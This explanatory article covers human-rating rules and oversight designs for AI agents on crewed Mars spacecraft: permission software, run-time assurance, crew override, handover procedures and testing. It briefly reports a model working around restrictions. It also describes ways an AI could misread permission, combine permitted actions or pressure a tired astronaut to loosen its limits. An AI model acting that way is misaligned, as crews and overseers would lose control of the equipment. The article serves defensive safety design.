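Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a spacecraft is acceptably safe to carry people. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit, which would include a new Mars ship. NASA's general technical standard for human-rating (NASA, 2023) has nearly identical provisions. Its human-systems standard (NASA, 2026), which covers how people work with equipment, adds detailed requirements for automation.

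| Subject | Provision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flight control | The crew can "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft" | Bayt |
| Override | The crew can "manually override higher-level software control/automation" when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event" | Bayt |
| Shutdown | The operator can "safely override and shut down automated systems or subsystems" | Human-systems standard |
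| Failures | The ship has "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic hazards" | Bayt |
| Dangerous software | The ship can "mitigate the hazardous behavior of critical software" | Bayt |
| Loss of contact | The ship is capable of "autonomous-from-Earth operation" of functions whose loss would be catastrophic | Bayt |
| Unresponsive operator | Automation must "maintain safe operations if the human operator does not assume control when requested" | Human-systems standard |

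Under NASA's manual-control rule for steering, a crew that can only choose among options offered by the automatic guidance does not have manual control. For other equipment, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system if the mission requires it, or if doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. One control can operate several parts. In Bayt's example, a throttle can replace separate controls for all the valves that feed an engine.

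"Autonomous" in these rules means independent of Earth, so a function the crew performs by hand can qualify. The rules include an exception for slow hazards when a spacecraft is available to take the crew home, but it would rarely apply to a crew on the way to Mars.

The failure rule also exempts the hull's main structure and other hazards that designers cannot reasonably control with a backup. Emergency equipment, such as breathing masks and fire extinguishers, does not count towards the required tolerance. Identical backups do not automatically satisfy it either. Bayt calls the simultaneous failure of identical software the "most insidious" kind and says space programs can provide another way of doing the job, which may include dissimilar software, or show that the crew has time to restore the software. Otherwise, they have to justify accepting the risk. Restarting may help if an AI program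 has crashed, but it will not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

None of the provisions in the table mentions learned models, and NASA's general human-rating standard does not mention AI. The automation requirements in the human-systems standard date from 2023, and NASA did not materially change them in the July 2026 revision. The requirements should still apply to AI because they define systems by what they do. Any software whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophe counts as critical, whether programmers wrote its rules or it learned them from examples.

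Some of the requirements will be hard for a learned model to meet. One is that a decision aid has to notify the operator "when a problem or situation is beyond the aid's capability." A conventional program can do this by checking a list of the faults it covers. But the three language models tested on spacecraft anomalies were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so a low confidence score would not have been a reliable warning.

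### Separating evidence, advice and commands

In October 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues published a design that limits what an AI agent can do during an emergency. A language model coordinates the work and talks to the crew, but separate programs keep the record of evidence, rank the possible causes and check permissions. The model cannot change its own authority or declare the problem solved.

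The record distinguishes between "no ammonia found", "the measurement failed" and "nobody has measured it". It also keeps a history of every decision, which programs can add to but not rewrite. Mission control can review this history later, despite the communication delay.

The design divides actions into those that gather information and those that change the ship or commit the crew to a consequential response. The AI can choose information-gathering actions only from a limited list. The crew must approve consequential actions, which fixed software then carries out the same way every time. Conventional safing can still act without crew approval if engineers have authorised it in advance. When nobody is aboard, the system may carry out only reversible actions that people have already approved.

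In a scenario based on the 2015 ammonia alarm, the process runs as follows:

1. Conventional software isolates the ventilation, and the AI asks the crew to move to a safe area.
2. The AI asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noises before leaving.
3. A diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false instrument reading and another cooling fault.
4. The permission software rejects a proposal to send a person in and allows a robot inspection instead.
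5. The robot finds no ammonia. The crew approves a restart of the suspect instrument, and fixed software performs it.
6. The area stays closed until a separate air measurement and the crew confirm that it is safe.

The team built a prototype with a small talking robot as the crew interface and a wheeled robot for inspections. The AI models ran on a local computer, so the system did not depend on Earth. In the demonstration, the wheeled robot drove itself to a mock heat exchanger and took a real photograph, but its ammonia reading and the spacecraft's telemetry were simulated. The whole sequence worked, from the alarm to the final check.

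The demonstration shows that the parts can work together. It did not measure whether the system improved diagnosis or crew performance, which Lopez-Francos and colleagues leave for later studies. They also plan to test the system with missing, delayed and conflicting evidence, which would be harder than a run in which the robot's answer is conclusive.

Such tests should cover the design's weak points. The right explanation might not be among those the diagnostic program ranks. Astronauts might approve whatever the screen recommends, particularly if they are out of practice. Gathering information can also change the state of the ship, as when the crew runs a pump to see how the pressure responds, so engineers would have to check each item on the list for side effects.

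### Why the AI should not enforce its own limits

An instruction never to switch off a scrubber without approval works only if the AI agent interprets it correctly every time, alongside sensor data, procedures and messages from the crew. The agent might mistake an astronaut's question for permission, or switch off the scrubber with a different command. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's model, Claude, that had minimal real-world impact, including some in which it worked around restrictions.

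A separate program between the AI and the equipment can check commands without relying on the AI's interpretation. Suppose the AI sends a command to switch off scrubber A. The program checks whether an astronaut has approved that exact command, whether the approval is still current and whether scrubber B is running. If any check fails, the program blocks the command. This works only if the AI has no other route to the equipment and cannot edit the program or create approvals.

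Hobbs and Li describe a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. A simple program that engineers fully understand monitors the output of a complex controller, which can also be a person, and changes that output when necessary to keep the system within safe limits. They consider this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, because nobody can yet prove enough about how a neural network will behave.

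External limits prevent forbidden actions more reliably than they prevent bad decisions. A program outside the AI can block a command to stop every fan, but it may allow the AI to slow the wrong one. Several permitted actions can also add up to something dangerous. If the AI may reduce a fan's speed by 10 percent at a time, seven reductions will cut it by more than half. The program therefore needs limits on each command, on the total change and on the condition of the cabin.

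The program that limits the AI's actions should not depend on the same sensors as the AI. Even with accurate readings, strict limits could block a useful action in an unforeseen emergency. The crew needs a way to change those limits, but the AI should not be able to change them or pressure a tired astronaut into doing so with repeated requests.

### Whether manual override is enough

Nearly all the likely users in Anderson's survey wanted a human override available at all times. Spacecraft designers have not always welcomed such requirements. In slides on the history of human-rating, NASA lists manual control among a few requirements that "always generate the most consternation".

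An override is useful only if the crew has time to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and act before harm occurs. Astronauts could probably reverse a mistaken scrubber shutdown, since they would have hours to do it, but they could not count on diagnosing a bad decision about a leak if they had only 90 seconds. The automation requirements in NASA's human-systems standard, including the override, do not apply when a person would have too little time to intervene successfully.

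To check a faulty AI, the crew also needs a separate path to the original sensor readings, such as the temperature reading that contradicted the valve's signal in the cooling scenario. The human-systems standard requires automation to show its current state, health and settings, along with a projection of what will happen next. Those displays help, but they are not enough for this check.

Working controls can be just as hard to guarantee. In 2021, controllers could not command Nauka's thrusters to stop. NASA requires crews to be able to start emergency responses without a working display, for example by pressing a fixed button on a panel. Such a button will still fail if it relies on the same broken cable or power supply as the system it is meant to override.

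An override also depends on refresher training, because someone has to know when to intervene and how to run the equipment afterwards. NASA acknowledges in its standard that automation can erode crew skills, but still requires that people be able to operate a system manually if the automation fails. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2023) goes a little further and calls on designers to show, as far as possible, that crew members can recover a system after a failure.

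If each of these four conditions held independently in 95 percent of emergencies, all four would hold in only 81 percent (0.95⁴). In practice they would often fail together, because a power failure can shorten the time available, blank the displays and disable the controls.

### How a crew would take over

Switching off a misbehaving AI does not restore the air supply, so something else has to run the equipment while the crew investigates. A simple rule-based controller could do this as a dissimilar backup. One possible sequence is:

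1. An astronaut withdraws the AI's permission to command the affected equipment. The AI can still display data and answer questions.
2. The rule-based controller takes over the equipment.
3. The crew compares the original sensor readings with the AI's record, and checks for any action it had started but not finished.
4. The crew chooses whether to run the equipment by hand or leave the simple controller in charge.
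5. The AI gets its permission back only when an astronaut grants it, after the crew has corrected any false information in its records.

If the crew could withdraw the AI's permission to control one machine at a time, they could stop a mistaken scrubber command without losing help with power and cooling. Vera lists the ability to inhibit autonomous systems among the technologies that crews still need. NASA's human-systems standard requires clear procedures for each change between automatic and human control, including the state of the system before and after. It attributes earlier close calls in spaceflight to operators who delayed particular actions at specific times. Each handover should therefore make clear whether the crew or the AI is controlling the equipment.

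### When automatic action is safer

Some hazards develop too quickly for anyone to take over. Hobbs and Li give the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on US F-16 fighter jets in 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It had reportedly saved 13 pilots by 2023. Requiring the pilot's approval would have defeated its purpose, because a pilot who has lost consciousness or not seen the ground cannot give approval.

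NASA's general human-rating standard also requires a crewed spacecraft to start an abort automatically when it detects that its launch rocket is about to fail catastrophically. The crew and ground controllers must be able to start an abort too, since they may have information that the software lacks.

People can also turn a manageable situation into an accident. Mir's collision happened during a manual docking, and controllers nearly let the Columbus heat exchanger freeze in 2013. NASA's human-rating rules require a ship to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe, even if a part has already failed.

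Crews can also cause harm by rejecting good advice. In the comparison of approval and automatic action, an unpractised crew that always answered in time would let through a wrong action 3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for automatic action. If the crew also rejected 2 percent of the correct actions, its total error rate would rise to 4.9 percent. Human approval would then have almost no benefit, and even an occasional late answer would make it worse than automatic action.

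These arguments justify automatic action for certain hazards, but they do not justify letting a learned model choose the action. The F-16 system contains no machine learning. It performs one simple manoeuvre, and only after a pilot would normally have reacted. Its designers put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. In a study of this type of system, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single mistake.

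The same approach suits a fast leak. Fixed software could close a valve or start a flow of oxygen within seconds, and an AI could then help the crew find the hole. Closing a hatch automatically would be more dangerous, because someone might be trapped on the leaking side. An AI could also help with the fast response if tests showed that it recognised real leaks better than fixed rules do, but a separate program would still need to limit it to a short list of actions.

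### Testing the AI and the crew before flight

A high score on a set of questions would not be enough evidence to give an AI authority over life support. NASA's software engineering handbook calls for an analysis of each hazard, an estimate of how quickly it takes effect, and documents showing how automation, safing and crew override would control it. Developers could use those estimates to set a required response time for each action, then test whether the AI and the crew can meet it.

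Engineers could first test the AI on recorded faults from the space station. They would give it the measurements in their original order, without revealing how each emergency ended, and compare its proposed actions with what controllers did and what later proved correct. Next, the AI could run alongside real operations without being able to issue commands. Engineers could then connect it to life-support equipment on the ground and deliberately break pumps, valves and sensors. They should also try to get forbidden commands past the permission software, using expired approvals, misleading messages and combinations of permitted actions.

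Tests of the AI alone would not show whether a crew could supervise it. Simulated missions would need to include surprise emergencies in which the AI makes mistakes or becomes unavailable.

| Trial | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI | It proposes a sound action | How often the crew wrongly refuses |
| Mistaken AI | It proposes a plausible but harmful action | How often and how quickly the crew stops it |
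| Withdrawn AI | It shuts down partway through a repair | Whether the crew finishes before harm would occur |
| Outdated AI | It returns after an outage with old information | Whether the crew notices before restoring its authority |
| Silent crew | Nobody answers its requests | Whether the ship remains safe |

Trials in which the AI is right matter as much as those in which it is wrong, because a crew that rejected everything it proposed would catch every error but lose all the benefit. Some trials should come after months of reliable service, when the crew has had time to become dependent on the AI. The researchers should also look at how much results vary around the average. If the times crews took to regain control were normally distributed, with a mean of ten minutes and a standard deviation of five, about one crew in six would miss a 15-minute limit.

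Bayt prefers an uncrewed flight test before a crewed one where feasible. An uncrewed flight could test the AI's connections, computers and permission software in space, but not whether astronauts would take over correctly. Lunar missions might provide some of that evidence while messages to and from Earth still take only seconds.

### Checking updates during the voyage

Before each crewed mission, NASA re-examines the human-rating certification and looks for changes it doesn't cover. A Mars voyage of about 32 months counts as one mission, so engineers might update an AI model several times between those reviews. NASA fills part of this gap in its software handbook, which calls for safety reviews of all software changes to confirm that critical functions can continue if the crew is "unavailable or incapacitated".

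A model update can introduce new mistakes even if it reduces the total. Suppose the old version mishandles 50 of 1,000 simulated faults and the new one mishandles 30. If the old version handled ten of those 30 correctly, the crew may still trust the new version with faults like those ten. Engineers should compare the versions case by case and tell the crew which kinds of fault the new version handles less reliably. They should leave the permission software unchanged during a model update, so that a mistake in the new version does not also weaken its safeguards.

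After installation, the new version could start by only giving advice and regain its other permissions as it passed further checks. Real emergencies would be too rare to provide enough evidence for those checks. Engineers would need at least 150 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled from 5 to 10 percent. At the space station's rate of 29 urgent alarms a year, collecting that many would take more than five years. The crew and ground teams would therefore have to rely mainly on recorded and simulated faults. A copy of the system on Earth could be tested on thousands of these without using the crew's time.

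Mission control could then send the results, but only the crew could test whether it could still work without the new version. Soon after each update, the crew could run a drill in which the AI is withdrawn partway through a simulated fault. If the astronauts can no longer restore the air supply in time, the AI's authority should stay low until they have practised, except for hazards that only automatic action can stop.
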